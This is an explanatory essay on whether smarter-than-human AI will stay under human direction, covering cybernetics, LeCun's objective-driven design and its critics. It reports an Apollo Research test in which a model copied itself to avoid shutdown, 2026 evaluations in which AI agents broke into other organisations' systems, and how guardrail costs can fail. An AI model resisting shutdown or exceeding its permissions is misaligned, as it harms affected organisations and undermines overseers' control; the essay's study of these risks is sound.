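# Whether advanced AI will amplify human thinking under human control

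## What it means for AI to amplify human intelligence

Intelligence amplification means using machines to increase what people can understand, solve or do, while people still choose the goals. The idea took shape in the 1950s and 1960s and has returned as a forecast about advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Some researchers, including the computer scientist Yann LeCun, expect AI systems to become smarter than people and keep working toward goals that people set. Others expect that if AI systems become more capable than people, they will end up in charge.

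The forecast that AI will amplify human thinking under human control often relies on a comparison with the brain. The cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, does much of the perceiving, planning and reasoning. "Limbic system" is a loose and contested name for brain structures involved in emotion, drives and memory, which many accounts describe as older than the cortex. In the usual account, the older structures supply the wants and the more intelligent cortex works out how to meet them. A reward signal, in a brain or a computer program, marks how good an outcome was and so shapes what the system does later. It is one possible way for a simple part to steer a more intelligent one. People might then have the same relation to AI as the older structures have to the cortex, supplying the goals while AI works out how to meet them.

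AI already does work of this kind in several professions. *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (Di Santi and Florida, 2026) lists diagnostic support in medicine, code generation and the synthesis of research literature. Some of this software answers one question at a time. Other programs, called AI agents, carry out a task in many steps, such as searching files or running code, and choose each step without a new instruction.

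The word "amplify" covers three separate questions: whether AI raises what people can do (amplification), whether human goals determine what the system tries to achieve (direction), and whether people can notice what it is doing, judge it, and correct or stop it (oversight). The answer can be yes to one and no to another. A navigation app that routes drivers past a sponsor's shops helps them get around, but the sponsor partly determines its direction. An assistant that works through ten thousand documents overnight may do exactly what its user asked and still leave the user unable to tell where it went wrong.

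### The electronic amplifier

In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, a textbook on control and communication in animals and machines, the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby (1956) described an amplifier as a device that emits a lot of something when given a little of it. In most amplifiers, the input controls the flow of power from a reservoir rather than being enlarged itself. In a radio set, a faint signal from the aerial shapes a much larger current from the battery or the mains, and that current drives the loudspeaker. Ashby's other example was a crane, whose driver puts effort only into moving switches, not into lifting the load.

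He added that two people can disagree about whether the crane amplifies anything. Its designer knows that the power coming out never exceeds the total power going in, while the man with ships to load sees only that a movement of the hand now lifts a locomotive. Both are right, and the same is true of AI. The ability it gives its user comes from data, computation and other people's engineering. It doesn't make the user cleverer, just as a crane doesn't make its driver stronger.

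An amplifier can distort its input, so that the output still depends on the input but no longer has the same shape, as when an amplifier at full volume flattens the peaks of the music. The AI counterpart is a system that pursues a skewed version of what its user wanted. A worse failure occurs when the output stops following the input altogether, as when a microphone is too near its own loudspeaker and the system howls at full power with nobody speaking. The AI counterpart is a system whose activity no longer depends on what anybody wants. How closely the output must follow the input depends on the job. Ashby noted that a radio amplifier needs the same ratio of output to input along the whole scale, while a crane only has to multiply the driver's effort by a large factor.

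The image of amplification is misleading in one respect, because a good assistant should follow a user's wishes but correct the false beliefs that come with them. *AI as Equalizer or Amplifier* (An, 2025) argues that on complex tasks the quality of the output depends on the user's expertise, because an expert frames the problem better, spots bad answers and knows how to steer the next attempt. The paper also points to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with their users. An expert's feedback improves the answer, but when a novice makes a mistake, the model returns it better phrased instead of correcting it. The evidence is An's informal observation of some 10 to 20 colleagues at one software company, with no fixed tasks and no blinding, and he offers it as a source of hypotheses.

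### Ashby's selection machine

In *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier*, Ashby (1956) observed that nobody had scored an IQ above 200 on intelligence tests, and concluded that waiting for another Archimedes was a poor plan for solving problems beyond human reach. He noted that the Romans could have bred stronger slaves, but the real gain in strength came when engineers used power sources outside the human body. He wanted a machine that would do the same for intellect.

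Ashby's argument starts from the claim that producing answers is easy. Thirteen symbols, each drawn from a set of fifty, can be arranged in 50¹³ (about 2⁷³) ways, and one of those arrangements is the identity cos²x + sin²x = 1. By Ashby's calculation, the random collisions of molecules in a cubic centimetre of air, read as a binary code, produce this identity more than a hundred thousand times a second. A doodling child may also write it, along with many false variants. After learning mathematics, the child stops writing the false ones. For Ashby's purposes, intelligence is appropriate selection, which means picking the right item from a set of possibilities.

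Selection can be measured in bits, each of which halves the number of possibilities. Ashby imagines needing a plumber and choosing between the only two he knows, Brown and Green. Choosing Green is a one-bit selection. His secretary then finds Green's number among 50,000 in the directory, which is a selection of log₂ 50,000, or about 15.6 bits. The small choice leads to a much larger one because the process has two stages, and the second draws on another source of selection. In a mechanical example from his textbook, a water bath needs 36,500 corrections a year, each up or down, which amount to 36,500 bits of selection. If building a thermostat takes 1,000 bits, the thermostat supplies about 36 times as much selection in a year as its builder put into it.

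Ashby argued that the designer picks the test and the machine finds what passes it. He was answering the objection that a machine can select only what its designer made it select. *Intelligence Amplification*, a dictionary entry in Principia Cybernetica Web, gives chess as an example. A program can beat its programmer's judgment if it computes more alternatives and improves with its record of wins and losses, but not if it holds only the programmer's list of good moves.

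Ashby built a demonstration machine, the homeostat, from four connected boxes of electrical components, each with a needle. It tried one after another of about 300,000 random combinations until the needles settled at the centre. Ashby did not know in advance which combinations would work. He proposed using the same method on society. People would name the conditions they wanted, such as fewer than 100,000 unemployed, fewer than ten violent crimes a week and a family income of at least £500 a year. A machine coupled to the economy would then reject arrangements until it reached one that met all the conditions.

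Even Ashby doubted whether such a search could finish in time. A thousand quantities with a hundred possible values each give 100¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations, far too many to try. If the machine could settle each quantity independently, it would need only 100,000 trials, which would take a little over a day at one per second. He hoped that social problems would, to some degree, divide into independent parts like this.

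If Ashby's machine worked, it would undoubtedly amplify human intelligence. People would direct it only once, when they wrote down the conditions, and only as far as their wording specified. A permanent curfew, for example, might meet the crime figure. Ashby describes the machine as "acting without further reference to the designer", and his design includes no step at which anyone reviews an arrangement before the machine tries it on the country.

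In the textbook, Ashby also suggests that genes hold too little information to specify an adult's behaviour in detail. Instead, they build basic regulators in the newborn, and these shape the cortex into a much better regulator, with the environment supplying the missing information. A simple controller can therefore produce one with greater capacity. Ashby remarks in passing that the two have different goals, one to build and the other to keep the organism steady, and in his scheme this difference is harmless. But his argument is about capacity, and it gives no reason to expect that the more capable regulator's goals will suit the simpler one.

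### Symbiosis and augmentation

In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider wanted a closer partnership, like that of the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it, which cannot do without each other. Computers of his day needed a complete statement of a problem before they could start work on it. Licklider hoped computers could also help people work out what the problem was.

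In the spring and summer of 1957, Licklider kept a diary of what he did during the hours he counted as work. He found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went into getting ready to think: looking for information, calculating, plotting graphs or teaching an assistant to plot them. When he compared six experiments on how well people understand speech through noise, he spent several hours converting the results to a common measure before he could read off the answer in a few seconds. He also admitted, with some embarrassment, that he had chosen what to attempt largely by whether the clerical work was feasible. Licklider knew that one man timing himself was an inadequate sample, and saving time on plotting would not necessarily produce better ideas. But the diary shows where he expected computers to help. They would retrieve, calculate, simulate and plot, while people set goals, framed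 hypotheses, judged results and dealt with the rare situations for which no program existed. In diagnosis and pattern-matching, the computer would have a clearly secondary role.

Licklider wrote that people would set the goals, "of course, at least in the early years", but he did not expect this to last for ever. He thought it entirely possible that machines would one day outdo the brain in most of its functions. A study group working on Air Force problems had estimated that machines alone would do little thinking of military significance before 1980. That left perhaps five years to develop the symbiosis and fifteen to use it, though Licklider allowed that the fifteen might be ten or 500. In *Licklider 1960*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (2023) reads him as saying that augmentation may be a passing stage on the way to full automation, but one long enough to deserve thought. Licklider's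 paper, a founding text of the amplification tradition, therefore offers little support for the view that human direction will be permanent.

In *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, defined his aim as increasing a person's capability to approach a complex problem, understand it as needed and solve it. His example is an architect working at a large display screen with a computer he calls the "clerk". The architect enters a floor slab and some walls, and the building appears on its hillside. When he checks whether glare from the windows could blind drivers, the clerk computes that one window will reflect strongly onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. After he enters each batch of specifications, the screen shows the revised scene, and he examines and adjusts it before going on, so he directs and oversees the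 work in steps small enough to follow. If an AI agent instead returned a finished design after an hour, the architect would lose this step-by-step control, even if the design were good.

Engelbart at first rejected the term "intelligence amplifier", which he credited to Ashby, because he did not plan to make people more intelligent. He accepted it once he took the added intelligence to belong to the whole system of a person and the language, tools and methods the person has trained in.

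In *The extended mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) asked where the mind stops and the rest of the world begins, and defended an "active externalism" on which the environment helps to drive thinking. In their best-known example, Inga remembers the address of a museum, while Otto looks it up in the notebook he relies on. The comparison rests on the parity principle. In a later wording by Clark, quoted by the philosopher Michael Wheeler, the principle is that a part of the world belongs to a cognitive process if we would without hesitation count the same process as cognitive when it happened in the head. Even if an AI assistant passes this test, the question of who controls it remains open. Someone who rewrites Otto's notebook can send him to the wrong street, and a company that updates an assistant could mislead its user in the same way. Being inside the head does not guarantee control either,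 since a craving is part of a smoker's mind but works against what the smoker has decided.

### One difficult case, handled three ways

A doctor sees a patient with months of fever, weight loss and joint pain, and the first tests show nothing. She writes down the three conditions she suspects and asks an AI system what she has missed and what evidence there is against the one she thinks most likely. The system suggests a rare disease. She reads up on it, finds that it fits, and chooses a blood test over a biopsy because the patient dreads surgery. The AI has amplified her intelligence because she reaches a diagnosis she would not have reached alone, while her goals and judgment still shape the result.

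When a doctor pastes a patient's record into an AI system and adopts the diagnosis and treatment plan it returns, she is delegating, because the system's judgment determines the result. This may be the better choice if the system is more accurate than she is. Delegation need not end human direction, because she still chooses the goal, a healthy patient. Oversight is easier to lose, because her signature on the plan provides little of it unless she could have recognised a bad plan.

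Under replacement, the hospital gives the patient's record to an AI agent that orders the tests and starts the treatment, with no doctor on the case. Human goals may still govern the agent through the hospital's rules, but no clinician has become more capable. Some systems fall between amplification and replacement. Licklider described systems in which the remaining people mainly do what engineers found infeasible to automate and are there "more to help than to be helped". A doctor whose job is to scan paper records and sign forms would be in that position.

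The same software can serve all three arrangements, so telling them apart takes measurement, and the result depends on the baseline. Engelbart's definition compares a person with help to the same person without it. Di Santi and Florida use a stricter baseline, comparing the person and machine together with whichever does better alone. Their Cognitive Amplification Index is the difference between the two performances, divided by the better solo performance. They also test the person without AI at intervals, and count the arrangement as amplification only if unaided skill holds steady or improves.

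In an invented example, the doctor alone gets 60 of 100 hard cases right, the AI alone 80, and the two together 75. By Engelbart's standard she has gained 15 cases. The index is (75 − 80) / 80, or about −0.06, because the patients would have done better with the AI alone. If the pair scored 84, the index would rise to 0.05. Di Santi and Florida also gauge dependence on the machine by dividing the AI's solo score by the joint score. With a joint score of 84, the ratio is 80/84, or 0.95, which is in the range they label AI-dominated. The label would apply even if the doctor had carefully reviewed every case, because the ratio reflects how good the AI is alone and doesn't show whose judgment settled the diagnosis. Testing the doctor without AI is more informative. If her solo score fell from 60 to 54 over a year while the pair still scored 84, her patients would be better off than before she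 had the system, but worse off whenever it was out of service.

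## Why some researchers expect smarter machines to follow human goals

Experiments with doctors and their software can test only existing systems, so the forecast that people will keep directing machines more capable than themselves depends on argument. The forecast's best-known advocate is Yann LeCun. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work on deep learning, the method behind most current AI. He was previously chief AI scientist at Meta and is now executive chairman of Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs, which is pursuing a different approach.

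LeCun gives three reasons for expecting smarter machines to follow human goals. He argues that intelligence doesn't bring a wish to dominate, that AI will extend human thought as earlier technologies did, and that engineers can design a system that plans only for the objectives people give it, within limits it cannot change. Any of these could be true without the others. For example, a system with no urge to dominate could still do harm if its objective were badly written.

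### Intelligence without a drive to dominate

LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador made the first argument in 2019, in the Scientific American article *Don't Fear the Terminator*. They define intelligence as the ability to acquire and apply knowledge and skills in pursuit of a goal, so the goal has to come from somewhere else. In animals it came from natural selection, which favoured instincts for survival and reproduction. Intelligence served those instincts, as horns and claws did. Horns don't give an animal a drive to dominate, and Zador and LeCun see no reason why intelligence should. AI systems did not evolve by natural selection, so on this view their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set.

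Zador and LeCun take their evidence from other intelligent animals. Orangutans live mostly alone, and the females do not seek dominance. Female Asian elephants live in cooperative groups without clear hierarchies, while the males fight over mates. The two researchers conclude that dominance-seeking correlates more closely with testosterone than with intelligence. A few chosen species can't establish a general law, but the argument depends only on high intelligence being possible without a drive for dominance, and the orangutan is a fair example.

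The Decoder's *'Apex species'* reported a later social media post in which LeCun made the same point. He expects AI to surpass people in every domain, yet he thinks humans will remain the "apex species", the one that sets the agenda. He noted that leaders often employ people smarter than themselves, and that most of those people don't want the leader's job. Designers would build AI to be like those employees.

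In an early 2024 interview with LeCun, TIME's interviewer objected that people with an urge to dominate are the ones who end up in power. If so, a single AI with that urge could take power even if most intelligent systems were docile. LeCun answered that building such a drive into AI would be stupid and that nobody would buy the result. If somebody did it anyway, he said, the contest would be "my good AI against your bad AI", with smarter, well-behaved systems acting as a police force. The interviewer pointed out that police depend on a near-monopoly of force, which freely available AI models would undermine. LeCun's argument now depended on a prediction that the defenders would have the better machines, and no longer on the nature of intelligence.

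### Seeking control as a means to something else

The philosopher Nick Bostrom accepts most of LeCun's premise. His "orthogonality thesis" holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. But Bostrom, and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro before him, expected capable systems to protect themselves and gather resources, because doing so helps with almost any final goal. Goals pursued because they help with another goal are called instrumental. The computer scientist Stuart Russell's usual example is a robot that can't fetch coffee if it has been switched off.

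An example with invented numbers shows that the robot can resist being switched off without having a survival instinct. Suppose its only goal is to deliver coffee, which is worth 100 points, and there is a 10 per cent chance that somebody will switch it off on the way. Setting off at once has an expected value of 90 points. Disabling the switch first loses 2 points through delay but removes the risk, so that plan is worth 98. If the robot compares only these two figures, it will disable the switch. A penalty of more than 8 points for touching the switch would reverse the choice. But the robot might also lock the door or mislead the person who is about to switch it off, and the designer would need a penalty for each of these too.

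Quanta Magazine's April 2026 essay *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* reports a disagreement about this reasoning. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, told the magazine that any sufficiently intelligent agent able to form subgoals will work out that it must survive to achieve the goals people gave it. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, replied that a person asked to fetch a cup of coffee doesn't start by accumulating the world's resources. She is right, but that person also cares about friends, manners and the law, and has little chance of seizing those resources. Her example shows that an intelligent agent can pursue a goal without trying to take control, but not what a machine would need in place of those other motives.

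The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo raised a different objection in the same essay. He holds that a system cares about survival only if it has something like a living body, which must keep repairing itself or fall apart. Survival would then have to be its basic goal rather than a subgoal. His argument is a good reason to doubt that current software fears death. But it does not apply to the claim about planning, because the coffee robot disables its switch without caring about anything.

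Hinton has also cited a test in which a chatbot copied itself to another server when it faced replacement, and concluded that such systems want to survive "like we do". Quanta examined transcripts of a similar test by Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI. The researchers instructed the model to advance renewable energy at all costs, and gave it a company email that announced the shutdown and explained how it could copy itself. These prompts make the test poor evidence of a spontaneous will to live. The test does fit Hinton's narrower claim, since the instructions Quanta quotes mention only the energy goal, and the model had to keep running to pursue it. It does not show how often this would happen under ordinary instructions.

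### Whether selection could make AI selfish

LeCun's first argument also assumes that nothing like natural selection will act on AI. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, thinks such selection is already happening. In *The Selfish Machine* (2025), the philosopher Maarten Boudry sets out Hendrycks's argument and a reply that Boudry wrote with another philosopher, Simon Friederich.

The biologist Richard Lewontin listed three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, they pass on their traits, and the traits affect how well they survive and reproduce. Hendrycks finds all three in AI. Companies build different models, each new version inherits much from the last, and weak models lose out in the market. He expects competition to favour agents that are deceptive, power-seeking and only weakly bound by moral rules.

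Boudry and Friederich agree that AI meets Lewontin's conditions, but dogs meet them too, and breeders have made most dogs friendly. The outcome depends on who does the selecting. Blind selection tends to produce selfishness, while breeders get the traits they select for, including aggression in some breeds. Biologists call an animal domesticated when people control its reproduction, and AI meets that test because people decide which models to develop and release. Companies also try to remove bad behaviour when it appears. LeCun makes the same point about customers when he says that nobody would buy a domineering AI.

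The domestication argument has a limit. Darwin wrote, in a passage that Boudry quotes for another purpose, that human breeders can act only on "external and visible characters". A breeder can see which puppies bite, but a developer selecting among AI models sees only how they behave in tests, so a model that behaved well in tests and badly elsewhere would still be selected. How far domestication protects people therefore depends on how good the tests are.

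Boudry also accepts part of Hendrycks's conclusion. He thinks it could be dangerous to let superintelligent AIs compete in a truly Darwinian setting, where the most ruthless survive and multiply. He sees no sign that this will happen soon, and cites aviation as a fiercely competitive industry that became safer because passengers demanded it. The comparison holds only if customers can recognise an unsafe product and rivalry doesn't push companies to cut people out of decisions.

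### The printing press and the research staff

LeCun made his second argument in a speech to the UN Security Council in December 2024, recorded in *9821st meeting* (2024). He said that AI will amplify human intelligence and that everyone will have a virtual staff of assistants. He also predicted that systems surpassing human intellect will arrive, probably over the next decade or two, and that they will "do our bidding and remain under our control".

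Ashby had compared his amplifier with engines, but LeCun compares AI with the printing press because he expects it to spread knowledge and bring a new period of enlightenment. He repeated the comparison at the VivaTech conference in Paris in 2026. According to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*, he described large language models, the systems behind current chatbots, as a means of spreading knowledge rather than generating it. He said that people who want to block them as dangerous resemble the authorities who once resisted the press.

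A printing press makes knowledge easier to share, but it has no objective and does not choose between actions. Comparing AI to it therefore supports the claim that AI will amplify human thinking, but does not address whether humans will direct it. The comparison already fits AI agents poorly, because they run code and act on other computers, and it would fit the planning systems LeCun wants to build even less well.

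In the interview *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun expects AI to work like a team of diligent research assistants. Even if the assistants are better researchers than the scientists they work for, "we will still be their boss", because people will use them for human purposes. He compares this to a PhD adviser working with a student, except that the student is supposed to become independent eventually.

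A human boss has advantages that may not carry over to AI. Employees need their salaries, can lose their jobs, and are subject to the same laws as their employer, and most have consciences. LeCun's comparison shows that intelligent subordinates can be content with their position, but designers would have to build the source of that contentment into an AI.

LeCun also said that research managers who want breakthroughs should hire the best people, give them "a very long leash" and get out of their way. James Manyika, a senior executive at Google, asked whether the same would apply to AI systems once they are capable enough. LeCun answered that it would only if the main ideas in AI are already in place, and he believes they are not, which explains why he wouldn't hand research over to AI now. But if AI systems also do better work with more freedom, managers will have a reason to give them more,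 and will then know less about what the systems are doing.

Microsoft's *Extending Human Intelligence Through AI*, a 2026 research post by a product manager and a university professor, reached a similar view for different reasons. Drawing on the philosopher Edmund Husserl, it argues that language contains structures of human understanding, built up through experience of a stable world, and that language models learn those structures from text and extend them without the contact with the world that corrects human mistakes. The post therefore treats safety as a property of the whole system, including the controls that engineers place around a model, and holds that the builders' responsibility "cannot be delegated to or shared with models". This is a sensible rule about who must answer for an AI system, but it doesn't show that the people responsible can control the system.

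### How objective-driven AI would work

LeCun does not expect good behaviour without careful design, and he doesn't think language models can provide it. French Tech Journal's *Yann LeCun on What Comes After LLMs* reports that he considers them intrinsically unsafe. He told Manyika that developers can train a model on common questions, but there are infinitely many possible questions, and the model may produce nonsense outside the cases it was trained on.

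His alternative is objective-driven AI, in which a system plans only to meet the objectives it is given, subject to built-in limits. An abstract for one of his talks, NYU Abu Dhabi's *Objective-Driven AI*, makes a strong claim for it: the objectives include guardrails that "guarantee the system's controllability and safety". LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, describes the underlying design. When the system reasons about what to do, it goes through these steps:

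1. A perception module turns sensor data into an estimate of the current state of the world, s[0].
2. An actor module proposes a sequence of actions, a[0], a[1] and so on.
3. A world model, which is a learned simulator, predicts the state that each action will lead to: s[t+1] = Pred(s[t], a[t]).
4. A cost module gives every predicted state a number, higher for worse states, and adds the numbers up.
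5. The actor revises the sequence to lower the total, and repeats the simulation until it finds no better plan.
6. The system carries out the first action or the first few, observes the result and starts again.

Engineers have long used this procedure to control machinery, under the name model-predictive control. LeCun's version differs in that the system learns its world model and part of its cost function. The total cost of a plan is

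F = Σ C(s[t]), where C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s).

The sum runs over the predicted states. IC is the intrinsic cost, which contains the system's basic drives. It is "immutable", meaning neither learning nor outside interference can alter it. TC is the trainable cost, or critic, which learns to predict future intrinsic cost and can direct the system towards subgoals.

In later slides LeCun (2023) divides the objectives in a way that makes the safety claim clearer. A task objective measures how far the predicted state is from the goal, and an immutable guardrail objective covers safety. Slides from April 2026 by LeCun (2026) keep this division. In simplified form, the system looks for the sequence of actions with the lowest value of

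F = Σ [task cost(s[t]) + guardrail cost(s[t])].

A language model may learn from examples to refuse dangerous requests, but an unusual prompt may get past this training. In LeCun's design, the planner includes a guardrail cost in the total for every plan it considers, and no prompt can remove it. This is an advantage if the cost measures the right thing.

### A robot with two routes

Suppose a hospital robot has to deliver medicine. (The numbers are invented.) The fast route takes 20 seconds but passes a patient in a narrow corridor, and the robot's world model predicts a 4.2 per cent chance of hitting him. The slow route takes 60 seconds and avoids everybody. Each second adds one point of task cost. The guardrail cost is 1,000 points multiplied by the chance of hitting someone, or 42 points on the fast route.

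| Guardrail cost | Fast route | Slow route | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| As intended | 20 + 42 = 62 | 60 + 0 = 60 | Slow |
| Penalty 10 per cent too low | 20 + 37.8 = 57.8 | 60 + 0 = 60 | Fast |
| Patient not recognised as a person | 20 + 0 = 20 | 60 + 0 = 60 | Fast |

With the penalty set at 900 points instead of 1,000, the robot takes the dangerous route. Nothing has malfunctioned, because the planner has correctly found the best-scoring plan and the guardrail is still as its designers wrote it.

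A much larger collision penalty would steer the robot away from the fast route, but it could also stop the robot from delivering the medicine. At a million points, a 10 per cent error no longer matters, because the fast route's expected penalty is about 42,000. But every real route carries some risk. If the slow route has a 0.1 per cent chance of a collision, its expected penalty is now 1,060 points, and if the penalty for leaving the medicine undelivered is 300, the robot stays where it is. Designers could instead forbid any plan whose predicted risk exceeds a fixed limit, which would be closer to LeCun's comparison of guardrails to inviolable laws in his UN speech.

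Neither remedy helps in the last row of the table. If the robot's software doesn't recognise the patient in a wheelchair as a person, the predicted risk is zero. Any penalty multiplied by that risk is also zero, and any limit on the risk is satisfied, even an inviolable one.

Two details of the 2022 paper also cast doubt on the "guarantee". First, the intrinsic cost is a weighted sum of terms, and a configurator module adjusts the weights to suit the task. A safety term that nobody can rewrite still has little effect if its weight falls close to zero, so the configurator needs limits too. Second, the system can act without planning. LeCun proposes training a fast "policy module" to imitate the results of planning, much as a practised driver stops thinking about each turn. In this mode the system doesn't use the world model or the cost module. The guardrails influence its behaviour through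 training, but they don't check each action before it happens.

### What belongs in the intrinsic cost

The robot's designers knew what they wanted to prevent, but deciding what to put in the cost module is much harder for a system that can do scientific research or run a company. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who works on brain-like designs, makes this his main objection in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023). LeCun writes that the intrinsic cost determines the nature of the agent's behaviour, but he only suggests what it might contain, such as pain, hunger, curiosity, enjoyment of human company and something like empathy.

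Byrnes thinks several of these drives would work against human control. If low battery charge counts as hunger, the system has a reason to secure its own power supply, because people might decline to recharge it. A curious system has a reason to escape from people who give it dull work. Removing these drives wouldn't solve the problem, because curiosity may be necessary for learning. Even a useful aim, such as designing a better solar cell, can give a system reasons to seek resources and avoid interruption.

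The kinder drives are supposed to counterbalance the others, but Byrnes argues that nobody knows how to write them. In one method he considers, people label video frames according to whether someone nearby is happy, in pain or praising the robot. Engineers then train a network on the labels and freeze it inside the cost module. The system might learn to lower its cost by watching films of happy people, and then edit the films until some odd texture lowers it more than any real person could. In another example, the system keeps people drugged and grateful.

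Byrnes says the frozen network may err in situations unlike those in its training, and the critic may wrongly predict the future cost of plans unlike any the system has tried. Planning makes both errors more dangerous, because a system that searches many plans for the lowest cost will tend to find those whose cost it has underestimated. A hospital robot that could compare a million routes, or invent new ones, would be more likely to find such a plan than one with only two routes.

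One reader replied that in LeCun's design the cost module receives the world model's internal description of a situation, not raw video. Byrnes accepted that this might reduce the first error. But he noted that the internal description keeps changing as the system learns, while the cost module has to stay fixed, so a guardrail could lose its meaning even if no one altered it.

Byrnes thinks the problem probably has a solution, since human brains have drives too and many people are kind. He wants researchers to find it before they finish the rest of the design, because otherwise they could learn how to build a powerful, callous system before they know how to build a friendly one.

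LeCun generally answers such warnings by saying that engineers will solve these problems as they go. He told TIME that there are millions of ways to build bad AI, but what matters is whether there is a way to build it well. He expects a long and arduous process in which designers improve the guardrails as systems become more powerful, not a single day when somebody switches on a giant computer and it takes over. The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether mistakes in the cost module will show up early, in systems too weak to do much damage. A trial run would probably reveal the wheelchair error, but it might not reveal an error that appears only when a system can invent plans its designers never considered.

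### AI agents that exceeded their scope in 2026

Events in 2026 showed what current AI agents may do to complete a task. In July, during a cybersecurity evaluation, agents built by OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, OpenAI published a technical report on the incident, and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published an independent investigation. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part, and judged that they were mainly trying to understand how the evaluation scored them. Anthropic, another AI developer, disclosed in July that its models had breached three real organisations during evaluations that it had set up incorrectly.

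People set the tasks in these evaluations, and the agents exceeded their permissions. If METR is right about the motive, the break-in at Hugging Face looks like the pursuit of an instrumental goal, since knowing how the scoring works helps an agent score well. That goal requires no wish to survive or dominate, so the break-in is compatible with LeCun's claim about intelligence. But it counts against his assurance to TIME that AI will be subservient because people set its goals.

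The agents in these incidents were built on language models, which LeCun already considers unsafe, and had no separate, immutable cost module to score each plan before they acted, so the incidents don't directly test objective-driven AI. The complete system he describes does not exist. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* quotes a talk in which he lists what is still needed, including world models learned from sensory input and the ability to plan actions to fulfil an objective. Researchers have made progress on some parts. Meta's V-JEPA 2, for example, is a world model that can support planning. SBS's *Yann LeCun Launches AMI to Challenge the LLM Paradigm with World Models* (2026) reported in February that AMI is also working on world models. LeCun told Manyika that a few conceptual breakthroughs are still missing.

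The incidents suggest one test for the design once it exists. A planner in the same evaluation would also benefit from knowing how the scoring worked. To stop it from breaking into another company's computers, its guardrail cost would have to cover unauthorised access, and its world model would have to recognise when a plan involved a break-in, even by a method its designers had not foreseen.

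## How innate drives steer the cortex

LeCun's suggestions for an intrinsic cost, such as hunger, pain and enjoyment of company, come from animals. In animals, small innate circuits do seem to guide a much larger cortex whose knowledge is mostly learned. Neuroscientists only partly understand how this works, and the best-known account is wrong.

### The three-layer brain

Rajmohan and Mohandas (2007), in *The limbic system*, trace the name to 1878, when the French anatomist Paul Broca described a "great limbic lobe" (from the Latin *limbus*, "border") around the inner edge of the cortex. In 1937 the physician James Papez connected this region with emotion, and in 1952 the neuroscientist Paul MacLean coined the term "limbic system".

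MacLean later proposed the "triune brain", the theory that people have a reptilian core for movement and basic bodily functions, an emotional layer that evolved in early mammals, and a neocortex that brought language and reason. The neocortex is the six-layered sheet that makes up most of the human cortex. Steffen, Hedges and Matheson (2022), in *The Brain Is Adaptive Not Triune*, quote his description of "three interconnected biological computers, each having its own special intelligence". The astronomer Carl Sagan made the idea famous in *The Dragons of Eden*, and Elon Musk describes a two-layer version.

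Comparative neuroscientists, who study how brains differ between species, rejected the theory long ago. *Your Brain Is Not an Onion With a Tiny Reptile Inside* (Cesario, Johnson and Eisthen, 2020) explains that evolution did not build the human brain by adding layers to a reptile's. Living reptiles and mammals descend from shared ancestors, and all vertebrates have the same basic brain regions, including structures related to the human cortex. Evolution mostly reshaped these regions, as it reshaped the forelimbs of bats into wings. The theory's "reptilian" core included the basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain that help select actions, but Scientific American's *Revenge of the Lizard Brain* says that even the earliest jawed fish had them. All mammals also have a prefrontal cortex, the front part of the cortex, which people associate with planning.

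Psychology students still learn the discredited version. Cesario and colleagues checked 20 introductory textbooks published between 2009 and 2017. Fourteen discussed brain evolution, and 12 of those contained at least one error of this kind.

MacLean's division of labour also fails, because parts of the cortex and brainstem, as well as the limbic system, are active during an emotional response. The hippocampus, which most lists include in the limbic system, matters mainly for memory. Steffen and colleagues write that the term "limbic system" is no longer in common use for these reasons, but some researchers still find it helpful.

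*Dual computational systems in the development and evolution of mammalian brains* (Imam, Kielo and colleagues, 2026) calls the lizard-brain story "utterly false" but reports a two-part pattern in the brains of 182 mammal species. After accounting for overall brain size, the researchers found that species with a large olfactory (smell) system tended to have a small neocortex (correlation −0.63). The nine-banded armadillo, which forages by smell, has a hippocampus twice the expected size and a neocortex 2.8 times smaller than expected. The researchers' explanation is that vision, touch and hearing need orderly maps, in which neighbouring cells represent neighbouring points, while smell and memory need scattered connections. Artificial neural networks that they trained on each kind of information developed the same difference. The pattern concerns how the two parts represent information and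 is not evidence that either part sets goals for the other.

### Byrnes's two subsystems

Steven Byrnes also rejects the triune brain theory, but he divides the brain in two according to which parts have to learn their content. In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems*, he assigns more than 90 per cent of the human brain's volume to a learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, hippocampus, amygdala, striatum (part of the basal ganglia) and cerebellum. Its outputs are close to random early in life and become useful through experience. The rest is the steering subsystem, chiefly the brainstem and the hypothalamus, a small structure at the base of the brain that regulates hunger, temperature and hormones. Genes specify most of this subsystem's circuits. Byrnes believes the earliest vertebrates had simple versions of both subsystems.

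This boundary divides the traditional limbic system, with the hippocampus and amygdala on the learning side and the hypothalamus on the steering side.

Some innate circuits act without the cortex. A mouse runs when a dark shape expands overhead, because the shape may be a hawk and the mouse may not survive long enough to learn this. Byrnes argues that genes can't build this reflex through the visual cortex, since each animal's cortex learns its own patterns and no gene can specify which neurons will represent a hawk. The brainstem therefore needs its own visual system, the superior colliculus, which detects a few important things such as motion, faces and threats.

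Other innate circuits shape what an animal learns. When a person is short of food, the hypothalamus produces hunger and makes getting food more rewarding. Squirrels may get an innate reward for burying nuts, and humans for gaining status. The two species then learn very different things, even though their learning machinery is similar.

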